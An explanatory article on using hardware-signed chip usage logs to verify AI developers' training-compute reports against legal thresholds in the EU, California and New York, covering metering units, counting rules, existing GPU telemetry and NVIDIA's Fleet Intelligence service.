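# Hardware-signed usage logs for verifying training-compute reports

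## Training-compute reports and the proposal to have hardware sign them

A hardware-signed usage log is a record of how much work an AI chip has done, digitally signed with a key stored in the chip or its server. Researchers have proposed using these logs to check training-compute reports, in which AI developers state how much computation they used to train their models. Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and under all three the developer does the counting. If the chips kept the count, signed it and tied it to a customer's account, a regulator could compare the developer's figure with a record that the developer could not easily edit.

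### Training compute and the machines that supply it

Today's AI models are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. A computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, calculates how far the output is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. These steps consist of additions and multiplications. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is an operation, or FLOP (from "floating-point operation", after the way computers store fractions). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. FLOP/s, by contrast, is a rate, the number of operations per second.

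Most of this arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips specialised for it, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. A host, a server with an ordinary processor and operating system, loads the program, feeds in the data and reads out the results, usually for several accelerators at once. Fast network links join the hosts into a cluster. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent from a cloud provider, which bills an account by the chip-hour (one accelerator for one hour).

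Legislators chose compute partly because it tracks what developers spend and build, and partly because it is convenient. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the EU's rules for such models took effect, the European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It uses compute anyway because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

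### Which laws use a threshold, and what they ask for

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. *Article 51* treats a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the market, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity.

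The duty to report falls on the provider too. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of the provider knowing that it will. The notification must include "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". If the provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself. Separately, the provider's technical documentation must state the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption, according to the annex in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can ask to see that documentation.

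Providers supply the evidence for their own compute figures. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) summarises the requirement that providers record how they estimated compute, either from the hardware (by tracking GPU use, for instance) or from the model's architecture. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A provider that notifies early, as Article 52 requires once it knows that it will cross the threshold, is reporting planned compute, which a usage log cannot confirm until the chips have run.

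California's Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The bill's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than that many operations, including later fine-tuning. Such a developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. If it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its risk assessments.

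The transparency report covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not include a compute figure. In California, the developer therefore adds up its operations in private and decides whether the law applies to it before anyone files anything. The legislature seems to have noticed this weakness. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, and to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

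New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is close to a copy. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats the 10^26 threshold and the contents of the transparency report, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office inside the Department of Financial Services, listing names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The statement does not cover compute either, though the office may add reporting requirements.

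President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to requiring a true compute report. It required developers to tell the U.S. government about any AI system whose training used more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The two state laws adopted its threshold but do not require developers to report the training run.

### Why the figure rests on trust

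An invented example, which later sections reuse, shows how little an outsider can infer. A developer rents 20,000 accelerators of the class of Nvidia's H100 for 100 days and trains one model on them. It declares 6×10^25 operations. The threshold is 10^26, as in California and New York, and since neither state asks for the figure today, the example supposes a regulator who has asked. (In the EU the same declaration would already be six times over the line.)

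The rental comes to 48 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second, about the peak rate of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No chip sustains its peak, because it has to wait for data, for other chips and for restarts after a failure. The true total therefore depends on utilisation, the operations actually done as a share of what the chips could do at peak.

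| Case | Operations per chip-hour | Utilisation | Total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip at peak throughout | 3.6×10^18 | 100% | 1.73×10^26 |
| Exactly at the threshold | 2.08×10^18 | 58% | 10^26 |
| As declared | 1.25×10^18 | 35% | 6×10^25 |

The regulator may know how many chips the developer rented and for how long, and still not know whether the model is above or below the threshold. That depends on whether the chips averaged 35% of their peak or more than 58%, and either figure would seem plausible to an outsider. The developer has the job records, the program code and the model's design. The cloud provider knows which account held which servers and for how long, and it may have some readings from the machines. If the developer owns its data center, no cloud provider has even these records.

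Honest mistakes can make the reported figure badly wrong. A team might reuse a utilisation estimate from an older, slower run, or leave out a stretch of training that crashed and was restarted. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point to complex model architectures as a particular difficulty and call for standard methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study published by the Commission's research service. A developer may also have reasons to understate the total, since a total below the threshold exempts it from the duties. An honest mistake and a deliberate understatement can produce the same declaration. The size of the gap helps a little in the example, because if the true total were 10^26, the declared figure would be 40% too low, which is outside the European margin of 30%. The two state laws give no margin.

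Erben and colleagues also discuss ways to verify a declaration, including comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Comparing methods is good at catching accidental errors, but it catches less when the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations. Whistleblowing requires an insider who knows about the problem and is willing to speak. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include the engineer who keeps the compute accounts. Cluster monitoring is the closest to the signed log, because its evidence would come from the machines.

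### One signed reading, from chip to verifier

Suppose accelerator 7,312 of the 20,000 has just finished an hour of training, and the meter on the chip shows 1.25×10^18 operations. The verifier, which is the regulator or an auditor working for it, wants that number without having to trust the developer.

A digital signature uses two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. A device uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing even one digit of the message makes the check fail, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, short of breaking the underlying mathematics. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates its own key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module that does not release the private key, and the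 public key is shared before any measuring starts. To show the verifier that the key belongs to a real accelerator and not to a program imitating one, the manufacturer usually signs each chip's public key at the factory.

At the end of the hour, chip 7,312 assembles a message with its identity, the time, the account and the count, and the security module signs it. The host then forwards the message. The developer or cloud provider controls the host and could withhold the message, but could not alter it undetected. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key. If the signature is valid, the count came from that chip and has not been altered since.

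The count itself may still be wrong. Firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, reads the meter, so an operator who replaced the firmware could get a genuine key to sign an invented number. Attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running, defends against this. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes if any part of the firmware changes, and signs that too. The verifier compares this fingerprint with that of the version the manufacturer released.

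The hardware root of trust takes the fingerprint. It consists of a small amount of code and a key, which the manufacturer fixes in the chip and no later update can change. When the chip powers up, this code runs first. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before letting the firmware start, and the firmware can then check whatever loads after it. Nothing on the chip checks the root of trust, so a flaw in it makes every later fingerprint unreliable.

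The count remains vulnerable while it sits in memory, waiting for a signature. O'Gara and colleagues would ideally collect it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change in normal use. Cloud companies already offer TEEs to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company itself, and the H100 has encryption hardware for this purpose on its link to the host. A usage log needs similar protection, but from both the cloud provider and the developer. Someone could still tamper with the TEE or the meter, which is the first attack that O'Gara and colleagues list. Building a meter that withstands tampering is a separate problem.

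### From better measurement to signed accounting

The call for a better count of training compute came before the laws that set compute thresholds. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, examined how AI developers could make claims that others can check. Its ninth recommendation was for at least one AI lab to estimate the computing power of a single project "in great detail" and to report on whether others could adopt the method. The purpose of this high-precision compute measurement was to make claims about computing power more useful and easier to compare. The lab would still have done the measuring itself. Secure hardware was a separate recommendation in the report, meant mainly to support claims about privacy and security.

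The two ideas came together over the next few years, and O'Gara and colleagues trace part of that history. In 2023 Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's parameters during training as a "transcript" for inspectors, and in 2024 Aarne and colleagues suggested using remote attestation from a secure hardware module to measure training. Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop in August 2024, and O'Gara and colleagues published a report from it in 2025. They call the idea compute accounting, the name used here, and define it as signed measurements of the computation in a training run. They say a regulator would want it because of the reporting thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act.

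They say their proposal still needs research. The chip "would require meters" for clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and they list the best choice of metric and how much metering would reduce performance as open questions. However, they say some mechanisms of this type might need only new firmware or drivers on existing hardware. They argue for starting the research before any government has decided to use such a mechanism, because changes to chips take years to reach the market.

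None of the three threshold laws currently gives a regulator a legal right to such logs. California's and New York's filings contain no usage data. The EU goes furthest. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access it may demand when it evaluates a model, including source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The list is open-ended, so the Commission could conceivably request chip records, but the access is meant for testing the finished model, not for auditing its training. A developer could also hand over signed readings voluntarily. The closest provision in the European rules is the GPU-tracking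 record that a provider may use for its estimate, but the provider does that tracking itself.

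## Deciding what the meter must count

The laws set their thresholds in operations, but a chip or its host could more easily record the hours it was in use, its clock cycles, the electricity it drew, or its rated speed. Converting any of these into operations requires another fact that usually only the developer knows. Counting operations directly avoids the conversion, but people can still disagree about which operations to count toward the model, because chips do a lot of arithmetic that is only loosely part of training.

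### Turning chip-hours into operations

In the annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) gives the usual formula:

operations = chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Invoices and the manufacturer's datasheet supply the first three terms, but only the developer can supply utilisation.

The H100's peak rate depends on sparsity and on the version of the chip. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote that halves the figure for work without sparsity. Sparsity means that the program has set half of the model's numbers to zero in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them. Without it, the H100 reaches about 989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89×10^14 operations per second, the value the Commission uses in a worked example. That figure is for the version mounted directly on the server's board. The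 plug-in card sold under the same name reaches only about 756 TFLOP/s, according to *H100*, a user guide from the university cluster Tübingen ML Cloud.

This more exact rate slightly lowers the ceiling for the example's 48 million chip-hours, to 1.71×10^26 operations, and barely changes the two utilisation figures (35% for the declaration, about 58% for the threshold). If the developer had rented the plug-in cards, the ceiling would be 1.31×10^26 operations, and crossing the threshold would require about 76% utilisation.

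General knowledge about utilisation narrows this a little. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for training language models at 20% to 60%, and the Commission assumes 50% in its own examples. For the 20,000 chips, the 20% to 60% range gives a total between 3.4×10^25 and just over 10^26. A regulator would be right to think the declaration is probably true, but could not rule out that it is false.

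The word "utilisation" also has two meanings. The range above refers to model FLOP utilisation, which is the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) that the cluster processes per second, divided by the number it could process at peak speed given the model's design. This measure covers only the arithmetic the model's design requires and ignores whatever else the chips did. Multiplying chips, seconds and peak rate by this percentage looks like a hardware measurement, but it gives the same total as an estimate from the model's design, so a regulator could not use one to check the other. The Commission asks for the average GPU utilisation without specifying which kind.

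### What each unit can show

| Unit | Reading for the whole rental | Operations per unit at the H100's 16-bit peak | What the regulator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 48 million | 3.56×10^18 | How busy the chips were |
| Clock cycles | 3.2×10^20 at full clock speed | 5.4×10^5 | How many cores worked in each cycle |
| Energy | At most 34 GWh, for the chips alone | 5.1×10^18 per kWh | How much of the power went into arithmetic |
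| Rated capacity | 2×10^19 FLOP/s | 1 for each FLOP/s, every second | Running time and utilisation |
| Operations | 6×10^25 if the declaration is true | 1 | Which operations count as training |

Chip-hours are the easiest measure to obtain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers estimate a customer's compute largely from data they already hold for billing, by multiplying time in use by core utilisation and peak capacity. Without utilisation, chip-hours give only an upper limit on compute, which is sometimes enough. Reaching 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic takes at least 28 million H100-hours, so a regulator could clear any developer that used fewer. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use the same logic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, and once inspectors had verified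 it, the operator would show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. The 48 million chip-hours in the example are too many for this argument to work.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Lockwood's published notes on the H100 list 528 tensor cores, the units that do AI's matrix arithmetic, and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz for low-precision work. Dividing the chip's peak rate by these two numbers gives 1,024 operations per core per cycle, or about 540,000 per cycle for the whole chip. Unlike a count of chip-hours, a cycle count would account for slowdowns caused by heat or a shortage of power. However, the clock keeps ticking while the chip waits for data, so a cycle count has nearly the same weakness as chip-hours unless the meter counts only cycles in which the tensor cores are working.

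Energy is an appealing quantity to meter because the electricity supplier measures it too. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and at full speed and full power 10^26 operations would take about 20 GWh. But chips also use power to move data, and the hosts and cooling use power too. The result also depends heavily on where the power is measured. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), by Li, Liu and colleagues at a company, reports about 0.26 of the team's own compute units per kilowatt-hour at a small Chinese site. That ratio matches the site's design capacity of 180 kW. It would be more than three times as high at the 54.5 kW that the team measured at the servers.

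Rated capacity can be known without a meter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that international agreements could set thresholds in FLOP/s as well as in total operations. The 20,000 chips could together reach 10^26 operations in 58 days at peak or 167 days at 35% utilisation. A rating therefore helps a regulator decide which clusters to watch, but it doesn't show what they did.

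Ratings also become less reliable when a cluster mixes different chips. Li and colleagues rated several chips relative to the H100 in two ways, once from published calibrations and once from datasheets. The results differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% in the other direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The team is promoting its own metering system, but gaps this large are a reason to distrust any single conversion factor.

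Counting operations directly removes the need to estimate utilisation, but the meter's designers still have to agree on what one operation is. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and published peak rates count that step as two operations. A meter that counted steps instead could show 6×10^25 for a run of 1.2×10^26 operations, making the developer appear safely below the threshold.

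### Estimating from the model's design

For the architecture-based estimate, which the Commission also accepts, developers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives an approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Erben and colleagues explain where the factor of six comes from. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four. In the example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take the declared 6×10^25 operations. Training it on 33 trillion tokens would take about 10^26.

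The approximation works well when its inputs are accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues find that the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25, about 6% below the 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation. Some designs need adjustments. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count.

A regulator may have trouble getting the inputs because they are among the developer's most closely guarded facts. Utilisation is usually less sensitive than architecture and dataset size, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation. They also recommend that developers report both estimates. Across 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That factor would raise a figure of 6×10^25 to 8.4×10^25, which is still below the threshold. A factor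 of two, the largest difference found in the earlier work they cite, would raise it above the threshold.

They propose settling such differences by taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (they use the harmonic mean in their annex, which makes little difference at this ratio). This seems a poor fit for a signed log. Suppose the hardware record showed 1.1×10^26 operations and the developer calculated 0.8×10^26. The geometric mean is 0.94×10^26, so the developer's low figure would pull the total under the threshold. If one of the numbers comes from a trustworthy meter, a regulator should ask the developer to explain the difference before averaging anything.

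The Commission's 30% margin applies to both methods. For a figure of 6×10^25, the margin runs from 4.2×10^25 to 7.8×10^25. The Commission allows it partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. That reason would not apply to a log of finished work, though disputes over definitions would remain.

### 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes computation faster but less precise. The H100, for example, performs 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, because models trained with the same number of operations reach nearly the same capabilities in either format.

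If 8-bit operations count the same as 16-bit ones, chip-hours become even less informative. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 48 million chip-hours could deliver up to 3.4×10^26 operations, so the developer would cross the threshold at only 29% utilisation, and its declaration would correspond to about 17.5%. A regulator who assumed 16-bit training when the developer had used 8-bit would underestimate the total by half. The minimum needed to reach 10^26 operations would fall from 28 million H100-hours to 14 million.

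A meter that counts operations in both formats needs no special rule, but one that counts hours or cycles must also record the format. Training often mixes formats, but Erben and colleagues consider the arithmetic outside the main matrix multiplications too small to matter. When one chip runs jobs in different formats at once, they suggest applying the smallest format's peak rate to all of them, which deliberately overestimates the compute.

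Counting all operations equally may become harder to defend as number formats shrink further. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with one-bit operations. Based on the energy each operation uses, Erben and colleagues calculate that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16 for these models. Equal counting would treat a one-bit operation like any other, so whoever specifies the meter would have to choose between that rule and weighting operations by energy.

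### Arithmetic that needs a rule

A meter on a chip counts everything that chip does, including repeated calculations, crashed runs and failed experiments. Rules are needed only to exclude some of that work or to add work done on unmetered chips.

Recomputation to save memory can create a large gap between the compute a developer honestly declares and the compute its chips perform. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs later. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations per parameter and token to the usual six, raising the total by a third. The Commission allows developers to leave this recomputation out, so the developer in the example could truthfully declare 6×10^25 operations while its chips performed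 8×10^25.

Smaller runs near the European threshold have the same problem. Suppose a provider declares 10^25 operations and its meters record 1.5×10^25. Repeating the forward pass once would add at most 0.33×10^25, so the provider would have to account for the remaining 0.17×10^25 with something else, such as experiments on the same chips. The 30% margin does not cover the difference, because it applies to errors in estimating the defined quantity, which excludes recomputation.

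*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the compute that a developer uses on the way to the final system, including recomputation, because every exclusion gives developers a way to game the total. There is a fair argument for leaving recomputation out, since it adds nothing to what the model can do, and two developers training identical models would report different totals just because one had more memory. But signed logs strengthen the case for counting it, because a total that includes recomputation can come straight from the meter, whereas a total without it depends on a subtraction that the developer supplies.

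Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a failure every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced its utilisation by only about 1%. Experiments can use much more compute than crashes waste. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what humans learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research. Erben and colleagues also exclude abandoned branches of training, because these don't contribute to the final parameters. Casper and colleagues would count those branches, but they concede that research contributing to many models will always be hard to assign to one of them.

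Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another AI model, needs its own rule because it may be generated on other chips or behind another company's service, where the developer's meters cannot record the computation. The Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic data unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes data the developer throws away, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count.

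Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals name synthetic data generation as part of training compute. They would count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so a count without the search would miss more than 99% of the work.

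Casper and colleagues praised the Commission's draft for counting teacher models, larger models whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one. The final annex excludes the training of these larger models. Casper and colleagues consider this the most serious loophole, since a developer can use a very large training run to improve a small model while reporting only the small model's training.

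| Item | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | What the count would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | May be left out | Count | A measure of how much the developer repeated |
| Experiments and abandoned branches | May be left out if only humans learnt from them | Count, with some grey areas | A label for each job |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count | Meters on the chips that generated it |
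| Training a teacher model | May be left out | Count | A link between the two models' records |
| Fine-tuning only to reduce risks to society | Count, since it changes the parameters | May be left out, with a justification | Evidence of its purpose |

Casper and colleagues exempt safety work so that accounting rules do not discourage it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two are hard to separate. A meter would record the same arithmetic whether or not the training was for safety.

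The meter must also count later fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, as SB 53 does. The EU counts fine-tuning before release toward a model's cumulative compute and applies a separate test to other companies that modify the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company can become the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold would be 2×10^25 operations. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have set a second threshold for further development of models it already covered.

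Training after the initial run used to take relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as initial training for Llama 3, but that later training made up about 20% of the total for DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step. If the declared 6×10^25 covered only the initial run and later training made up 20% of the total, the total would be 7.5×10^25.

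Some proposed definitions of training compute include far more than any meter could count. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines it as every computation that could have affected the finished model, including data preparation. The definition extends back through earlier AI models until it reaches something that a human changed significantly. This closes most loopholes in principle, but a signed log covers only computation on the chips that produced the log.

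Casper and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, an itemised report that gives a description, a calculation and a justification for each activity. Such a report could start from the meter's total, which in the example is 8×10^25 signed operations, then subtract 2×10^25 for recomputation to arrive at the declared 6×10^25. The unadjusted total is already below 10^26, so the regulator could tell that the work on those chips had not crossed that threshold without checking the subtraction. If the meters had shown 1.2×10^26 and the developer had subtracted 3×10^25, the legal outcome would depend entirely on the evidence for the subtraction.

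## What present chips and servers already record

An itemised report of this kind would start from a signed total, which no commercial GPU produces. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own use. It does have plenty of telemetry, the readings that chips and hosts report about themselves. Manufacturers built these readings to help engineers find faults and speed up programs, and some come close to a count of operations. But they reach a regulator through machines that the developer or its cloud provider controls.

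### Activity, traffic and job records

NVIDIA supplies two main tools. NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) is the interface behind the widely used `nvidia-smi` command. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) gathers readings from all the GPUs in a server and can pass them to a monitoring system.

NVML's GPU utilisation, the number most people see first, is nearly useless for compute accounting. It gives the share of the last sampling period (between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the chip) in which at least one program was running on the GPU. A program that keeps a single core busy can push it to 100%. If the 20,000 chips in the example showed 95% throughout, a regulator who multiplied that by their combined peak rate and the length of the run would get 1.6×10^26 operations, far above the threshold, even if the developer's declared 6×10^25 were correct.

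DCGM reports a better measure, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active. It takes a reading every second by default, and an operator can shorten that to a tenth of a second. If tensor-core activity averaged 35% over the 48 million chip-hours, and 100% activity meant the peak rate, the total would be 6×10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Like any count of cycles, a log of tensor-core activity also has to record the number format, because the same 35% in 8-bit arithmetic would mean 1.2×10^26 operations. Even then it may overstate the work, because a core can be active while handling a partly filled block of numbers.

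DCGM also reports the activity of the units that do 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic outside the tensor cores, the use of the chip's memory, and the traffic to the host and other GPUs. Memory and traffic readings can help show what type of work the chips were doing, but they don't convert into a count of operations.

The chip also has performance counters that are more detailed than these summaries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) uses an analysis by the research institute RAND to list what the H100 can count: operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over its two kinds of link. Engineers normally use these counters for a few seconds at a time to find the slow part of a program. A profiling tool chooses which events to count, clears the counters and starts. The chip can't track every event at once, so the tool may need to run the same piece of program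 several times. Because the count restarts with each measurement, it is fine for tuning but can't be used afterwards to measure 100 days of training.

Profiling can also interrupt the other readings. DCGM's activity readings use the same hardware counters as a profiler, so an operator generally has to pause them while a developer runs one. This leaves an innocent gap in the log, which a regulator would find hard to distinguish from a deliberate one.

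NVML can also keep a record of each process if the host's administrator turns the feature on. The record includes the process's running time, the share of that time in which the GPU was active, and its peak memory use. This could help an auditor separate a training job from the experiments around it. However, it doesn't count operations, new entries eventually overwrite old ones, and the administrator can clear the record. It also identifies a process only on one machine, so somebody still has to connect the process to a cloud account.

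AMD's management tool, AMD SMI, reports similar figures for activity, power and accumulated energy. AMD's profiling tools can also count instructions by number format, including the matrix instructions that do most of AI's arithmetic, so the regulator would not have to guess between 8-bit and 16-bit. For its TPUs, Google reports tensor-core utilisation, which is the number of operations performed in a sampling period divided by the maximum possible. This is close to the input the compute formula requires. Customers usually rent TPUs in Google's cloud, so Google has more control over the readings than they do.

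Cloud providers' own business records are coarser. Ansari says they cover hardware configuration, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth, and rates monitoring based on them as deployable now, but only within each provider's business.

### Power and energy

Every H100 reports its power draw and the total energy it has used since its driver, the host software that controls the GPU, last loaded. If the host restarts on day 90 of a 100-day run, the final total covers only the last ten days. A verifier who had saved readings throughout the run would see the total drop and could add the energy recorded before and after the restart.

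Yang, Adamek and Armour tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs for a 2023 study and found that the power sensors on the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, took readings that covered only 25% of the running time. Over 100 days of steady training, the resulting errors should mostly average out. They might not if the load rose and fell in step with the sensor, which is possible because training repeats the same cycle of calculation and communication.

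An auditor could compare the chips' figures with those from the server's power supplies or the building's electricity meter, after subtracting what the hosts and the cooling use. Converting energy into operations would still be difficult.

### Who can change a reading

Monfared and colleagues state that a privileged host, one whose administrator fully controls the machine, can reset, forge or suppress the on-chip counters. They give this as the reason for their experiments but do not test it. Much of the claim follows from how the tools work, though. Profilers clear counters by design, and anyone who can stop the monitoring software can suppress its readings. An administrator can also forge readings without access to the chip's internals, because the software that reads the counters runs on the host, where the administrator can change a number after it leaves the chip.

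The type of rental determines who the administrator is. If the developer in the example rents whole servers without virtualisation, it probably has full control of them. If it rents virtual machines, the cloud provider keeps control of the underlying hardware and can take its own power and usage readings. In that case, a regulator should prefer the provider's readings, unless the provider has a reason to protect a customer renting 20,000 chips.

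Ansari considers adapting the existing counters to be the cheapest route to on-chip metering, but also the weakest against cheating. Designers meant the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces expose them. Ansari still recommends using them in the near term for domestic regulation with cooperative providers. This seems right for catching honest mistakes. A team that forgot to report a restarted stretch of training has no reason to edit its telemetry, so even unsigned readings would probably reveal the error.

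### Testing a chip from outside

Monfared and colleagues looked for signs of GPU use that would remain detectable even if an operator had modified both the host and the GPU's firmware. A remote computer sends the GPU a puzzle containing fresh random numbers and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should take longer.

Researchers have built puzzles for different parts of the GPU. One makes the GPU search for an input whose hash (a short fingerprint of some data) falls below a target, which takes a lot of parallel work and memory. Another consists of long chains of squarings, where each step needs the previous result. A third multiplies 32,768 × 32,768 matrices on the tensor cores.

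The team then ran language models alongside the puzzles on the same GPU and measured response times. On a T4, an older and smaller data-center GPU, they collected 300 solutions to the search puzzle for each condition. Solutions took longer when the GPU was also running a model that occupied about 2 GB of memory, and longer still with one that occupied about 9 GB. The matrix puzzle, which they tested on an H100, also slowed more alongside larger models.

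Their clearest result came from a memory test. The challenger fills 60 of the H100's 80 GB of memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment within the next two minutes, it asks for a hash that requires reading that data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory, it has to travel back over a slower link. In 550 measurements, the gap between the two cases was more than 350 milliseconds, detectable even over a network. When the team also loaded Qwen2.5-72B, which is too large to fit beside the test data, some of the data spilled into the host's memory and the answers came late.

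These experiments are an early step, as Monfared and colleagues acknowledge. They set no alarm threshold and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. In the main memory test, they created the slow condition by deliberately placing the data in the host's memory, and the models running alongside were answering prompts, not training.

A more basic limit for checking compute reports is that the team did not calibrate the delays against a count of operations. A late answer shows that the chip was busy around that moment, but the regulator in the example has to tell 35% utilisation from 58%. In a ten-minute comparison, the puzzles that ran continuously also drew noticeable extra power, and the search and squaring puzzles clearly slowed the models. The memory test hardly slowed them, but it occupies three quarters of an H100's memory, which a developer in the middle of a training run can't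 spare.

Random memory tests could be more useful for checking a claim that chips were idle. If a developer told the regulator that 5,000 of its chips had done nothing for a month, running these tests during that month would make it hard to secretly train a large model on those chips.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centers, is the closest existing thing to a usage log that goes outside the operator's control. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it said that use was optional and that NVIDIA GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available on 11 May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026) and is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants.

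The operator installs an agent, a small program that runs on each host. The agent reads the GPUs through DCGM and related tools and sends the results to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can see its machines on a dashboard. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into machine details, which the agent collects once or whenever they change, and recurring measurements. The GPU measurements cover power, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and hardware error codes (NVIDIA, 2026).

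The agent exports data once a minute by default, and the operator can choose any interval from one second to 24 hours. Over the 100 days of the example, the default would give 144,000 exports for each server, but if each held only NVML's latest utilisation value, they would cover at most one second of every minute. The average could still be accurate for a steady run, although an operator who wanted to mislead would know when the readings were due.

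Other settings give the operator more direct control. According to NVIDIA, one determines whether exports include measurements at all, and another sets the address from which the agent collects its DCGM readings. Both have ordinary uses, since large clusters often run DCGM as a separate service. In principle, though, an administrator could point the agent at a program that generates plausible but false readings.

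NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. The company says the agent is read-only, makes no changes to the host's configuration and can write a sample of its output locally for inspection. Anyone can therefore check what the genuine agent collects, but the published code does not prove that a particular host is running that agent, because an administrator could change the code and build a new copy.

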